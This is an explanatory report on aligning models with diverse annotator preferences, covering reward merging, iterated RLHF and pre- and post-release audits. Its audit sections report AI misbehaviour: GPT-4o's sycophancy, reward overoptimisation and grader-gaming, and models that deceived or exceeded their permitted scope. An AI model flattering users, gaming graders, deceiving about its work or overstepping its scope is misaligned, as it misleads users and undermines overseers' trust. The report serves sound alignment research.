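The experiments used GPT-4 to simulate annotators with two conflicting sets of preferences. With equal numbers of annotators in each group, a single reward model correctly predicted 66.8% of one group's labels and 70.4% of the other's. When the first group was ten times as large, the model correctly predicted 71.6% of its labels but only 42.0% of the smaller group's, which is worse than guessing. When the groups were equal in size, the clustering procedure assigned every annotator to the correct group by its fourth round.

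The researchers then trained Tulu2-7B on three pairs of groups and had GPT-4 compare the trained model's answers with the original model's. The table shows the average of the three results.

| Training method | Win rate, first group | Win rate, second group |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Single reward, first group ten times as large | 55.0% | 45.4% |

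MaxMin learned its rewards from groups of equal size, so the middle row is the fair comparison. The second group gained about four points and the first group lost nothing. But each test used only 50 prompts, so a single win rate is uncertain by about seven points. The much larger gap between the second and third rows comes from balancing the pool, which ordinary RLHF can also do.

The method also has to compare rewards between groups. Bradley–Terry scores don't permit this by themselves, because adding a constant to all of one group's scores can change which group appears worst off. In the pooling example, leaving aside the drift penalty, MaxMin would give A 39% of the time if each group's less-preferred answer counted as zero, and 61% of the time if the preferred answer counted as zero. Group sizes don't affect the result under either rule, so a group of 1% would have as much influence as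 one of 40%.

### Giving different people different answers

A compromise is unnecessary if the model can answer each group differently. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to overlapping groups, such as women, parents and people over 60. Its algorithm keeps a separate mix of answers for each group and gives each user a weighted blend of the mixes for all their groups. After a user compares answers, the algorithm updates the mixes and weights of that user's groups.

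Under the same assumptions about how people choose, the algorithm achieves Gölz and colleagues' best possible distortion for every group at once. The number of comparisons it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group. If that group makes up 1% of users, the algorithm needs about ten times as many comparisons as it would if the group made up 10%.

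Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, from which they simulated one comparison per person. They measured each group's distortion against the best single mix of coffees for that group. For the worst-off group, distortion averaged 1.08 with the algorithm and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning. Serving all four coffees equally often scored 1.12, so learning from the pooled preferences was worse for that group than ignoring preferences entirely. The researchers chose the groups partly by looking at a reserved sample of the ratings. Choosing among four coffees is also far simpler than training a language model.

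Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) learn a separate reward for each person in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*. One person provides too few labels to train a whole reward model, so all the reward models share the part that describes an answer by a short list of features. Each person has their own weights on those features, so one person's reward might depend mostly on brevity and another's on warmth. The algorithm learns the shared features and everyone's weights together, then trains a policy on each person's reward. Its guarantees assume that one set of features can describe everybody's preferences and that people's weights vary enough to reveal all the features.

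When there is too little data to learn a separate reward for each person, Park and colleagues suggest grouping similar people and learning one reward per cluster. This reduces noise but adds bias for anyone who differs from their cluster. If someone prefers the shorter answer 80% of the time and their cluster does so 70% of the time, using the cluster's figure gives an error of 10 points, however many people are in the cluster. An estimate from the person's own labels has a standard error of 10 points after 16 comparisons, and the error shrinks with more. This calculation covers only one preference, and a new user who has labelled nothing would have to rely on the cluster.

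Personalised models cost more to train and store, and they may tell people only what they already like to hear. They also need some information about the user before answering, which may be impossible to get from an anonymous visitor.

### Rewards in proportion to opinion

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses no information about who the annotators are and replaces the single reward with a small set of weighted reward models. The set is calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the models that score one answer higher equals the share of people who prefer it. In the pooling example, models with 62% of the weight would score A higher and the rest would score B higher.

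The researchers prove that the set can be small. If a developer could copy the preferences of k randomly chosen people and weight them equally, the average squared error would be at most 1/(4k). Twenty-five reward models would therefore be enough for a typical error of 10 percentage points. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard), so they build an approximate one in stages:

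1. Train a reward model to predict the share of annotators who preferred each answer.
2. Calculate how far the current set is from the real share for each pair.
3. Train another reward model on those errors and add it to the set.
4. Readjust all the weights, and repeat until accuracy on held-out data stops improving.

On four datasets, sets of two to four models based on Llama 3 8B matched the vote shares better than any single model that always picks one answer could. The gains tapered off at around six models. Beating such a single model is a weak test, because an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can also predict a 62–38 split. The problem with the Bradley–Terry model is that policy training then turns that split into 99–1. Halpern and colleagues intend to avoid this by training a separate policy on each reward, but they tested only the reward models, which ranked sampled answers in noticeably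 different ways.

With the resulting policies, a developer could show the user several answers or combine them into one, pick the policy that fits the user's stated preferences, or pick a policy at random in proportion to its weight. Random choice would reproduce the 62–38 split and, like preference matching, satisfy only 53% of users in the example, while letting users choose could satisfy far more.

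Training costs rise in proportion to the number of reward models, and training a separate policy for each raises them further. Labeling also costs more, because estimating vote shares takes several annotators per pair. At the $1.30 per label that Banerjee and colleagues assumed, four votes on each of 10,000 pairs would cost $52,000, compared with $13,000 for one vote per pair.

### When several answers are acceptable

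All these methods start from records of which of two answers people preferred, but people may find both acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysians judge AI-written answers to 107 questions about local issues. Three people saw each question and marked each of three answers as acceptable or not. On 79% of the questions, at least two answers were each acceptable to two or more people. A method that keeps only the most popular answer would discard the other acceptable ones.

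That percentage alone doesn't show that the discarded answers represent distinct cultural viewpoints. Participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the questions would still have had two or more answers with majority approval. The participants' written reasons are better evidence. For instance, on the question of whether staff at a private company should use Malay, all three participants accepted a pragmatic answer about corporate life, and two also accepted one about language and national identity.

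Chua and colleagues argue that making people choose a winner can create the appearance of a single preference. If annotators find two answers acceptable but slightly prefer the style of one, RLHF with a weak penalty for drifting from the original model can train the model to almost never give the other. Also asking whether each answer is acceptable would take more of each annotator's time, but it would let a developer treat such pairs as ties or look for an answer that most members of every group accept. The researchers didn't train a model, so it's unclear how much the extra question would change a model's behavior.

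### Extreme raters, missing groups and right answers

Protecting the worst-off group can give too much power to people with extreme views. Siththaranjan and colleagues criticise RLHF for giving strong preferences too little weight, but they also warn that catering to the most extreme ones could be dangerous. Under MaxMin, a group can even gain by exaggerating its preferences. The pooling example shows this when each group's preferred answer has a reward of zero. If group 2 starts choosing B 99% of the time instead of 80%, the model gives A 32% of the time instead of 61%.

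Careless annotators cause a different problem. If a cluster of them clicks at random, its reward model will score all answers about equally. If that score is the lowest of any group's, training will keep optimizing for that group at the expense of the others, even though no answer can raise its score much.

Developers can reduce these risks by setting a minimum group size and checking that a group's reward model predicts labels held out from its training. Halpern and colleagues also show how to remove reward models that disagree unusually often with the population while limiting the loss of calibration. Neither step can reliably distinguish annotators acting in bad faith from those who sincerely disagree, and Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent annotators can itself change the results. To discourage exaggeration, Park and colleagues propose charging annotators according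 to how their reports affect the outcome, so that their best strategy is to report honestly. The proof assumes that annotators care only about money and about how close the merged opinion is to their own.

Datasets often lack information about annotator groups. MaxMin can find clusters of annotators, but only if the dataset records which labels came from the same person and each person supplied enough of them. Calibrated sets need only vote shares, which don show which annotators have similar preferences. If half of annotators prefer A to B and half prefer C to D, these could be the same people or different people. Recording demographics wouldn't necessarily solve this, since most disagreement lies within demographic groups. A method that protects women or older people as a group may do little for a minority within that group.

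Some disagreements also have a right answer. If 20% of annotators wrongly approve a dangerous dose of a medicine, a calibrated set would give their mistake a fifth of the weight, and MaxMin might train the model to satisfy those annotators. Developers should leave such questions to experts, as Coyne recommends, and use these methods for matters of taste and values. For highly contested topics, Halpern and colleagues suggest that a neutral answer may be safer than one that mirrors the population.

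Factual questions can also have more than one correct answer. Chua and colleagues give the example of asking when Malaysia became independent. Malaya gained independence in 1957, then joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963. A reward model trained to pick a single best answer would score one date higher, but a good answer would give both and explain the difference.

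## Does collecting fresh feedback and retraining remove errors?

The labels describe answers that the model gave before training changed it, no matter how a developer merges them. Developers can therefore collect judgments on the new answers and retrain, usually several times, a practice called iterated RLHF.

### Why a reward model goes stale

A reward model usually learns from answers from the supervised baseline. As training changes the policy, its answers look less like those examples, and the reward model must extrapolate to score them.

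Those guesses tend to be too high, because training favours whatever scores highly. Suppose answer quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model's errors are independent of quality and have the same standard deviation. Of 100 answers, the one with the highest score will on average score about 3.5 points above the mean, but its quality will be only about 1.8 points above, with error making up the rest. Real training compares far more than 100 answers and moves towards ones where the errors are larger, so it can end in overoptimisation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* credits Gao, Schulman and Hilton with demonstrating this in 2023, using a stronger reward model as the measure of quality.

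*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports unusually direct measurements of how fast reward models become outdated. It covers 15 successive versions of a Meta model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team retrained its reward model as new batches of comparisons arrived, then tested each reward model on every batch.

| Latest labels used in training | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
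|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October 2024 | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November 2024 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December 2024 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Within a month, the September model had lost most of its advantage over guessing, which would score 50%. Retraining restored accuracy on the newest batch and barely reduced it on older ones. On comparisons that annotators made while chatting with the model, the September model's accuracy on later batches was 50–51%. The product and its users' conversations were changing along with the policy, so the policy wasn't the only cause.

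### Early use of repeated rounds

In each round of iterated RLHF, the current policy writes new answers, judges compare them, and developers train a new reward model and then a new policy. Anthropic did this with crowdworkers for an early assistant (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*), and Meta did it for Llama 2 in 2023. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), both companies ran rounds about once a week, and Meta kept 1.5 million older open-source comparisons in its training data throughout. Lambert counts 14 stages of data collection for Llama 2.

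More rounds also bring more labels, which alone might explain an improvement. Bai and colleagues tested this by training policies on two datasets of about equal size. One held about 44,000 comparisons, mostly of answers from early models. The other held about 15,000 comparisons from each of three sources: the first dataset, models that generated several answers and kept the one the reward model scored highest, and models trained in repeated rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the second dataset, so fresher answers helped even without extra labels.

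Bai and colleagues' final reward model was also less accurate on later data, predicting 74% of held-out labels on the early answers, 70% on the selected ones and 67% on answers from the repeated rounds. They attribute the drop to good answers being harder to tell apart. They also worried that the policy's answers would become too alike for comparisons to be informative, so they collected answers from several versions of the model at once.

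### Four rounds with a simulated judge

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied the cycle of collecting feedback and retraining under controlled conditions. Their policy had 410 million parameters and their reward models had 70 or 160 million, all very small by current standards. A reward model with 7 billion parameters simulated the human judges. In each of four rounds, the policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, the simulated judge labelled the pairs, and the researchers trained a new reward model and then the policy. They repeated almost every setting with eight random seeds and tested the results on 2,000 unseen prompts. The penalty for drifting from the baseline was very weak (β = 0.0001), so the policy had plenty of room to overoptimise.

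After one round, the policy overoptimised badly. The judge's average score for its answers fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the baseline passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the baseline each round still had positive scores at that distance. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every setting. Even where the reward model and the judge gave similar average scores, the distributions of their scores diverged again as the policy drifted further from the baseline.

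The choice of training data had a large effect. Wolf and colleagues trained reward models on the latest 1,000 pairs, on an equal sample from every round, or on all the pairs so far, which came to 4,000 by the last round. Using all the pairs worked best, particularly at KL divergences between 50 and 200, and sampling from every round was slightly better than using only the latest pairs. Using all the pairs had the advantage of more data, but even the latest 1,000 gave much better results than the 1,000 in the first round, which again suggests that fresh answers matter as well as quantity.

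The researchers also tried combining the reward models from different rounds by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, or averaging their weights. With the 70-million-parameter reward models, none of these methods did much better than using only the latest model. With the larger reward models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest gave results close to those from keeping all the data, but both methods require running every past reward model during training.

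Whether policies recovered depended on where each round started. Policies that restarted from the supervised baseline were the most robust. Those that continued from the previous round's policy overoptimised again in the second round, and their average score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Starting from a point between the previous round's starting policy and its trained policy gave steady gains on average but didn't recover the worst runs. However, restarting from the baseline discards the previous policy's progress and limits how far training can go.

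### Whose errors does retraining remove?

In this experiment, the simulated judge is correct by definition, and it applies the same standard to the fourth round's answers as to the first. The results therefore show that retraining brings the reward model closer to the judge, but they can't show whether retraining corrects the judge's own errors.

A reward model's total error is the sum of two differences:

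score − target = (score − judge's view) + (judge's view − target).

Fresh labels reduce only the first. If a stale reward model predicted that annotators would choose the longer of two equally good answers 75% of the time, new labels could bring the prediction back to the 60% in the earlier example, but not to 50%.

Meta's model often answered in English when users wrote in Hindi, and the reward model favoured those English replies. The team collected extra preference pairs to correct the reward model, and added training examples based on failures in real conversations. On a difficult test set, the failure rate fell from 75% to 1.5%. The new labels could correct the reward model because annotators could recognise the right language. The new training examples probably also contributed to the drop.

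Emoji use rose sharply in versions 11 and 12, after many rounds of fresh feedback. Version 12 was preferred to its predecessor 70.7% of the time in a reward-model test based on users' conversations, well above the usual 50–65%, but only 43.7% of the time in a test based on internal conversations. Engagement was 2.9% lower among people who used the new version. Nie and colleagues call the process self-correcting, but the correction depended on staff noticing the emojis and changing the annotation guidelines and the mix of training data. Another batch of labels under the old guidelines might have rewarded emojis again.

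Meta was training for engagement, and that target also affects what counts as an error. Seven of the eight versions it released to the public increased engagement. Over the 15 versions, the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%. Nie and colleagues count this as an improvement, but the rise could include more flattery, which none of their listed measures would detect.

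### How a bias can grow from round to round

Retraining can also make the effect of a judge's bias worse. In the example of the two equally good answers, suppose the baseline gives each half the time and the drift penalty is β = 1. Training then multiplies the odds of the longer answer by 1.5. If every round penalizes drift from the original baseline, the policy gives the longer answer 60% of the time, however many rounds there are. If every round penalizes drift from the latest policy, each round multiplies the odds by another 1.5.

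| Round | Drift measured from the baseline | Drift measured from the latest policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 69% |
| 3 | 60% | 77% |
| 5 | 60% | 88% |
| 10 | 60% | 98% |

The judges are no more biased in the tenth round than in the first. Their preference has simply acted on the policy ten times.

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses such loops in general. It measures drift from a blend of the latest policy and the baseline, with weights of α and 1 − α on their log-probabilities. In the example, the log-odds of the longer answer then settle at log(1.5)/(1 − α), so the policy gives the longer answer 69% of the time for α = 0.5 and 98% for α = 0.9. When judges rank the answers consistently and α = 1, the policy ends up giving only the top-ranked answer. Mixing in comparisons from a fixed, more diverse source doesn't prevent this.

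When preferences form a cycle, the policy may never settle. Suppose three equally large groups of annotators rank three answers A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B. Two thirds of annotators then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. A policy that mostly gives A will move towards C, then B, then back to A. Chen and colleagues prove that this cycling can continue indefinitely when the reference point follows the latest policy. A varied annotator pool can therefore make repeated training less stable, although anchoring the policy to a fixed baseline and training less aggressively can restore stability.

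The paper's main proofs concern a close relative of DPO, and it reports similar behaviour for DPO itself. A simulation of thousands of rounds, using human ratings of four answers per prompt, produced both kinds of failure. The cycles were created partly by comparing different pairs of answers on different qualities, such as helpfulness, so the simulation doesn't show how common cycles are in practice.

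*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether traits compound over repeated training in actual language models. The researchers gave a small Qwen model a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical tone, then trained it with DPO over several rounds. In the training data, the latest model's answer was always labeled better than the original model's. When each round continued from the previous one, the trait often kept growing, sometimes to an extreme. When each round restarted from the original model, the trait grew in only one combination of settings, and it stopped growing after the second round.

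The growing trait was not always obvious from the quality of the answers. In many runs GPT-4o-mini, which scored the results, still rated the answers as coherent, although the sentences often became much shorter. Imitating the previous model's answers without preference training rarely strengthened a trait. When the models learned from documents written by their predecessors, a trait grew stronger in 12 of 270 trials.

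The preference for newer answers was built into the experiment, so the results show what a steady bias can do but not whether people have one. Roe and colleagues consider sycophancy a likely real example, because users may consistently reward agreement. They also cite work suggesting that people's preferences can drift towards what a model already does, which would make the judges' bias grow between rounds.

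Retraining can cause problems even when the judge is right. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) points out that the policy's answers determine what the next reward model learns from. If the policy keeps producing a narrow range of overrated answers, retraining on them may reinforce the reward model's errors. In the paper's small simulations, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the judge's preferences.

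Their remedy adjusts each answer's score using the change in that score between the last two reward models. An answer whose score has just fallen was probably overrated and may still be, so the remedy lowers its score further. They tested this on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters over 500 rounds, with another copy of the model as the judge. On 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, the corrected policy won 242 comparisons against ordinary iterated RLHF and lost 201, with 374 ties. A version that could consult the judge directly when adjusting scores won 440 and lost 256. Both comparisons were between trained policies, so they show that the correction helped, but not that ordinary retraining had made the model worse.

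None of these experiments followed human annotators from round to round, so how fast a real bias would grow is unknown. Restarting from the baseline is still a sensible precaution, since it worked best in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues and by Roe and colleagues. It prevents the bias from compounding but doesn't remove it. With β = 0.1, the policy in the example would go back to giving the longer answer 98% of the time in every round.

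### What each round costs

Wolf and colleagues used 1,000 labels per round. At the $1.30 per human label assumed earlier, four rounds would cost $5,200. A set of 15,000 comparisons, the size of each part of Anthropic's mixed dataset, would cost $19,500. Each run of four training rounds took about 35 hours on one Nvidia A100 processor, and scoring the results with the simulated judge took another 18 hours. A policy with hundreds of times as many parameters would need far more computing.

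Retraining on all past labels takes more computation than using only the latest ones. If every round brings n new labels and each new reward model trains on all labels so far, k rounds require training on n · k(k + 1)/2 labels in total. Four rounds of 1,000 new labels require training on 10,000, compared with 4,000 if each model used only the latest labels. Over 14 rounds, keeping all labels requires 7.5 times as much reward-model training. The extra computation is often worthwhile because the old labels have already been paid for.

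Bad timing can also waste money. Lambert advises collecting labels on answers from the current model or a closely related one, but companies may have to book annotators weeks ahead. If the training system isn't ready when the labels arrive, they can be out of date before anyone uses them. A team may also have to keep paying for comparisons of answers from a model it no longer trains. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that was never used in a final model.

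Developers can update a reward model without buying new labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives more weight to old comparisons whose answers the current policy is more likely to write. The paper reports a more accurate reward model and a better policy from the same data. But reweighting can't supply information about kinds of answers that nobody has compared, so a policy that has changed a lot still needs fresh labels.

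AI judges make extra rounds much cheaper. At one cent per label, 1,000 new labels cost $10. But an AI judge tends to repeat its mistakes, so a developer could run many rounds without correcting them. The gains in Wolf and colleagues' experiment shrank after the third round, so the money for a fourth may be better spent on experts or other judges who don't share the first judges' bias.

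## What do audits before and after release catch?

An audit measures a model or the data behind it. Unlike retraining, it changes nothing until someone acts on the result. Developers often do both in the same round, as Meta did when it tested its reward models on each month's new comparisons and then retrained them. Retraining on fresh labels moves the model towards the judgments of the people who gave them, whereas an audit can use a standard that played no part in training, such as a fact-checker's verdict or a census.

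| What to audit | How | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Show annotators the same pair twice, or pairs with a known answer | Carelessness, or a preference for length or confidence |
| Reward model | Score pairs that differ in one feature, and predict new labels | Biases it learned, and whether it has gone stale |
| Released model | Give it test prompts, and study complaints and usage | Biased, false or harmful answers |
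| Annotator pool | Compare its members with the population they should represent | Missing groups or expertise |

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that did well in most tests but turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI explained what happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called the first "relatively thin" but welcomed the detail in the second.

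The update changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. OpenAI already trained on several reward signals, and it added another based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also believes users' ratings probably made the problem worse, because they can favour agreeable answers. In the first post, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

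Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI considered it separately, but such changes can cause problems when combined. Suppose the existing rewards put a flattering answer 0.2 points below an equally good frank one, and each of three changes raises the flattering answer's reward by 0.1. With a drift penalty of β = 0.1 and a baseline that gives both answers equally often, the policy gives the flattering answer 12% of the time before the changes, 27% after any one of them and 73% after all three.

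OpenAI checked the combined model in several ways before releasing it.

| Check | Result for the April update |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good |
| A/B test, which gave the new model to a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's own experts | Some thought the behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
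| Safety evaluations | Aimed mostly at harm by malicious users |
| Evaluation of sycophancy | None in the release process |

The A/B test was not an independent check on the new reward, because thumbs ratings were among the measures OpenAI used in such tests. A model trained to earn those ratings was likely to do well. A larger test would have measured the same preference more precisely, but it would not have made the check independent.

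A few expert testers noticed something that a much larger and probably more varied group of users did not. The testers were experienced designers who knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, and they judged the model by it as well as by their own taste. The Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy. OpenAI also had researchers studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not turned their work into a test that a new model had to pass.

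OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had raised similar doubts about updates that turned out fine, so we can't judge from this episode how reliable their impressions usually are, even though their doubts look like a clear warning in hindsight.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. After two days of monitoring, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday night to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Monitoring after release caught the problem within days, but only after the model had reached a service with 500 million weekly users.

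OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to treating hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B test looks good. It planned to offer volunteers an early trial and to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

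On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to launch the model in October and offer it in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its task without checking back, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

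Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its permitted scope and whether it reported its own actions. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the model had become more persistent and that OpenAI needed to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence that helps a model finish a long task may also lead it past a restriction.

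OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published earlier that month, gives an idea of what such an audit involves. It lists tests of whether the model respects warnings, whether it deceives users about coding work, and how it behaves when its search tool is broken. OpenAI also tried to forecast misbehaviour by simulating the model's use on the company's own coding traffic. Two outside organisations, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, tested the model too. These may not be the tests on which GPT-6.1 Astra did worse.

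The case of GPT-6.1 Astra is relevant here because an audit stopped a release, although there is no established link between the model's behaviour and the diversity of its feedback. In 2025 OpenAI had used its deception tests mostly to track progress, and they did not usually block a launch by themselves.

### Problems that nobody wrote a test for

Developers often write a test only after something has gone wrong. OpenAI added sycophancy tests after the GPT-4o update. For GPT-6 Astra, it drew on an earlier incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to write a test of whether a model exceeds its permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

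A behaviour can still occur even if an audit scores it at zero. If a model exceeds its scope in 3% of cases, 100 independent trials have about a 5% chance of finding no failure. The result also applies only to the version tested. GPT-6.1 Astra came soon after a model with a perfect score on OpenAI's new scope test, but scope was one of the two areas where Astra did worse.

Rare failures are particularly hard to find before release. Suppose that 500 million people each have one conversation a week and the model fails badly in one conversation out of 10,000. That makes 50,000 failures a week, but a test of 1,000 random prompts would have a 90% chance of finding none. Monitoring after release covers far more conversations, but it works best for failures that users recognise and report. It may miss flattery, because people who enjoy being flattered may give the answer a thumbs-up.

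Social bias raises the same problem as sycophancy. A test of stereotypes about nationality may not reveal that a model gives worse medical advice to people who write in a particular dialect. A varied group of auditors can suggest more things to test, much as a varied annotator pool can identify harms the designers would not foresee. Each suggestion still needs a test with enough prompts and a clear standard for a good answer.

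### When the AI judge shares the model's bias

Developers increasingly use AI judges to score the answers in an audit. If the judge and the model share a bias, the audit can miss it even with a suitable test. The risk is greatest when the same judge also labelled the training data.

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 answers contain a flaw, and the AI judge can recognise 80 of them. In the best case, training on its judgments removes all 80. If the same judge then audits the model, it finds no flaws, although 20 per 1,000 answers still contain one. People who can recognise those flaws would have a 98% chance of finding at least one in 200 random answers. A small human sample can therefore expose a failure that a million more judgments from the same AI would miss, provided the people don't share its bias.

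In their position paper on annotator disagreement, Xu and colleagues describe another problem that both training and audits can miss. Training can reward a model equally for a decisive answer whether or not annotators agree about the question. AI judges often repeat the mistake in evaluations because they have to pick a single winner even when people's preferences differ. A model that takes one side on a divisive question can therefore score well with the judge in both training and the audit.

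The paper cites research that found that annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples in two public preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Fewer than a quarter of those disagreements came purely from annotation errors. An audit could record the share of people who preferred each answer and check whether the judge is less certain on examples where people disagreed.

A judge from a different company helps only if it makes different errors, but all five of Soumik's judges favoured formatted answers. Recent models may also have learned what AI judges like. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will value, which may differ from what the user wants. This is a commentator's impression, not a measurement, but developers could test it by comparing human and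 AI scores for the same answers.

### Do annotators' working conditions affect the labels?

Auditing the labels can reveal problems before they reach a model. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes checking for a problem that standard quality control could miss. It hypothesizes that stressful or distressing work changes annotators' mood, attention and emotional control, and so changes which answers they prefer. For example, someone who has spent hours labelling disturbing material might start to favour answers that offer immediate comfort.

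The labels then reflect an average over annotators' states. Suppose that rested annotators choose the more comforting of two equally good answers 50% of the time, strained annotators choose it 65% of the time, and strained annotators supply 40% of the labels. The pooled preference is

0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 65% = 56%.

More labels collected under the same conditions would not remove the extra 6 points, because strain pushes everyone the same way.

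Developers often check quality by measuring how much annotators agree, but this could make the strained annotators look better than the rested ones. In this example, two strained annotators agree 54.5% of the time, compared with 50% for two rested ones.

The proposed audit looks for traces of strain in the answers of publicly available chat models. It begins with standard tools that count emotional words or classify the emotion in a text. These tools can't distinguish a measured, therapist-like answer from one that immediately validates everything the user feels, because both sound positive. The audit therefore also measures how soon validation appears, how strong it is, and how much of the answer it takes up before other content begins. The paper gives five predictions and the effect size an initial audit should look for.

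So far this is a protocol and a plan for a pilot study, with no results from real data. The researchers say they still have to show that their proposed signature is reliable and valid. Most public evidence of psychological strain also comes from content moderation and safety labelling rather than from ranking ordinary answers. Strain could carry over if the same workers move between these jobs, but it is unclear how often they do.

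Even a clear pattern in a model's answers would not show what caused it. A model might validate users too quickly because annotators were strained, because people generally like agreement, or because the developer asked for warmth in its instructions. Telling these causes apart requires records of what annotators had seen, how long they had worked and when they took breaks. Public datasets rarely include such records and don't always show which labels came from the same person.

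A developer could run a more direct test by showing annotators the same pairs at random points during their shifts, then comparing early and late labels. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between 50% and 65% would require about 170 independent labels from each period. At $1.30 per label, the 340 labels would cost about $440. The test would show whether judgments change during a shift, but it would not detect strain that is just as strong at the start as at the end.

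### What outside auditors can't see

Outsiders can test a released model but usually know little about its annotators, because major developers largely stopped describing them after 2022. An outside auditor who finds a bias therefore can't easily tell whether it came from the annotator pool, the instructions, the AI judges or pretraining. Santurkar and colleagues had this difficulty in explaining the political lean of OpenAI's tuned models.

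The lack of disclosure also makes it hard to check a developer's claims about diversity. A company could say that it recruited annotators in 50 countries while collecting nearly all its labels in two. Besides the number of annotators from each country, an auditor would need to know how many labels each group provided, how the company recruited and screened annotators, and what instructions it gave them.

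Xu and colleagues recommend publishing each annotator's judgments separately. The original HelpSteer2 dataset gave only average scores, but a later version includes each annotator's score. With individual scores, an auditor can distinguish an answer that everyone finds mediocre from one that half the annotators love and half hate. If the dataset also identifies each annotator by a code, the auditor can look for annotators who contradict themselves or groups that the majority regularly outvotes.

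Publishing detailed records could expose annotators' identities, especially in a small pool. A developer could instead publish totals for large groups and let an independent auditor examine the full records under a confidentiality agreement. The public could check less for themselves than if the full records were published, but would have more assurance than if the developer only stated that its annotators were diverse.

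### Why an audit needs repeating

A model can pass an audit and later become unsuitable without changing at all, because people's values change. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model this process mathematically. In their model, each person has a personal AI assistant that keeps an estimate, M, of the person's values, V. The values best suited to current social conditions are E. At each step, three things happen:

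- The person learns from society, which moves V towards E by w(E − V).
- The assistant influences the person, which moves V towards M by α(M − V).
- The assistant updates its estimate, which moves M towards V by λ(V − M).

The full model also includes random changes and the influence of other people. Without those, if conditions E move steadily by an amount v at each step, the person's values end up trailing them by

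E − V = (v/w) · (1 + α/λ).

The assistant makes the gap larger because it keeps pulling people towards the values they used to hold. With w = α = 0.1, the gap is twice as large as it would be without an assistant if the assistant updates at a rate of λ = 0.1, and six times as large if λ = 0.02. If the assistant never updates, the gap keeps growing, because people's values move only half as fast as conditions do. Tomašev and colleagues call this risk value lock-in and suggest that assistants that adapt to changing values may be preferable.

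People in the model use their assistant more when it matches their values, so the person and the assistant can both fall behind while the person remains satisfied. The researchers call this a trust trap. An audit based on user satisfaction would miss it, just as OpenAI's A/B test missed the problem with GPT-4o.

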